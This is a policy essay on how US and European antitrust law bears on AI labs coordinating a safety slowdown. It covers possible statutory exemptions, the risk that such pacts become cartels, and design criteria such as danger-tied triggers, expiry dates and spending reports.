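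General guidance would help more companies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for low-risk projects, mostly limited to companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, so the largest labs would probably not have qualified together. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. New guidance could list safe ways to share information and specify when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason, but it couldn't overrule *Professional Engineers*.

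The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the authorities in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times as much. Joint research on testing methods could qualify. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output and, generally, agreements that limit members' research outside the venture. In 2004 Congress extended it to standards organisations, but not to the companies that take part in them.

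Felstead proposes amending the Act to permit output restrictions tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered hazardous capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. His alternative is a separate exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. An exemption copied from that law would cover warnings about a dangerous capability but not a promise to stop training because of one. Press reports in July 2026 linked Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to a bill for a narrow exemption.

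In such a bill, "narrow" could mean limits on the companies covered, the subjects they may discuss, the actions they may take or how long the protection lasts. For labs, the most important point is whether the bill lets them commit to slowing down or only talk about it. An exemption only for talks would let them design a pause and present it to Congress, but they would need further permission to carry it out.

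Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, an older law, offers a model for supervised cooperation. It gives companies an antitrust defence if they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement for national defence purposes. The Attorney General must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't reasonably work. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to help companies coordinate medical supplies. AI safety might fit the Act's broad definition of national defence, but a court could question whether Congress meant it to cover a slowdown in an entire industry.

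A binding government order gives the most protection, because a company obeying a legal command isn't conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers such legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Encouragement from officials isn't enough to give rival labs antitrust immunity. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity merely because government employees knew of their plan and tacitly approved it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord the labs signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it probably gives them no immunity either. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine,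 2026) reports that the administration was considering making it binding. Even a binding accord would protect only what it required, and this one doesn't require a common speed limit.

None of these American routes would bind the European Commission or the CMA. A lab that sells its models in Europe would still have to comply with Article 101, unless European law required the same conduct. An international pause would therefore need several governments to act, even if every company involved were American.

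### Should Congress grant an exemption?

One argument for clearer permission is that lawyers are cautious. Antitrust lawsuits can last for years, and a company that loses pays triple damages. A lab may therefore avoid a project that is 90% likely to be legal, especially if most of the benefit would go to the public. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield argued in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in 2021 that cooperation on AI safety can conflict with competition law but that careful design can resolve much of the conflict. Felstead adds that design can't fully resolve it for a coordinated pause, because the terms that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous.

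Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but the request seems to have broadened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the leading companies would use the exemption to protect themselves from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead under a different structure until Washington shows real leadership.

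There is good reason to be suspicious when a leading lab proposes a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown could have protected Anthropic's lead. In the race models, though, a leader with a secure lead can take more precautions, so a slowdown could both benefit Anthropic and make the public safer. A lab's proposal is therefore not necessarily insincere or dangerous just because the lab would profit from it.

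The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities should count as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. The most common answer was that antitrust agencies should give guidance but Congress shouldn't create an exemption. One expert warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if labs coordinated without clear rules.

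The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents, so their answers are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. But one respondent made the important legal point that if the agencies weigh lost competition against added safety, they may be doing exactly what *Professional Engineers* forbids, and other industries could ask them to weigh other social goals too.

The panel's majority is probably right about threat sharing, joint testing and open standards. The companies can explain how this cooperation improves products or informs buyers, and prompt letters from the Justice Department would remove much of their fear. Guidance is a poor basis for an agreement on the pace of development, because subscribers could still sue and a later administration could change the policy. If a slowdown is necessary, Congress should require it or put it under close public supervision.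 Elected representatives, rather than the companies that stand to gain, would then decide whether the danger justifies slowing down.

### Telling a safety pact from a cartel

A judge has to assess a pact by its terms, not the companies' stated motives, because a sincere pact and a cartel may describe their aims in the same words. A safety floor, such as a rule that nobody may release a model that fails a certain test, lets labs compete to pass the test sooner or do better than it requires. A ceiling on capability stops a careful lab from moving ahead even if it has solved the safety problem. The diesel cartel turned a legal minimum into a ceiling by agreeing not to do better than the law required. A pact that caps both capability and spending on safety would have no plausible safety purpose.

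The trigger for a pause also matters. A rule such as "no new models before June" could suit companies that want more time to profit from their existing ones, whereas "no further training of a model that helps a novice make a pathogen, until its developer has fixed the problem" is tied to a specific danger. Someone outside the labs should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the leading lab might otherwise choose a test that only its closest rival would fail. If Congress has authorised the scheme, a public body could collect each lab's results separately and order pauses itself, so that competitors wouldn't need to exchange their plans.

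Regulators can also check what labs do with the money they save by slowing down. If three labs each spend $10 billion a year on capability research and agree to cut this by 30%, together they save $9 billion a year. If they add $1 billion of that to safety research and keep their prices the same, the other $8 billion can go to profit. This wouldn't prove bad faith, since slowing down may be valuable in itself. But a lab that says it needs time for safety work should be able to show that it is doing more of it, and an exemption could require each participant to report its spending on capability and safety research to a regulator.

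Labs should keep competing wherever the danger doesn't require a limit. They have no safety reason to discuss subscription prices, divide up customers or delay harmless features such as a better calendar tool. Cartels also tend to punish members who leave, for example with a price war, whereas a safety scheme can leave enforcement to a public authority. Records of every meeting would help a court check for these signs of a cartel. Publicity alone isn't a defence, because a price-fixing agreement is still illegal if the companies announce it.

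An expiry date helps prevent a safety agreement from lasting longer than needed. A regulator could approve a pause for 90 days and require new evidence of danger for each extension, which would also force the labs to show what they had learned during the pause. The regulator should apply the pause to all models with the dangerous capability, including those of companies that didn't help write the rules. A start-up whose models are two years behind the frontier should be allowed to keep training better ones until they approach that capability, since stopping it earlier would mainly protect the leaders from competition.
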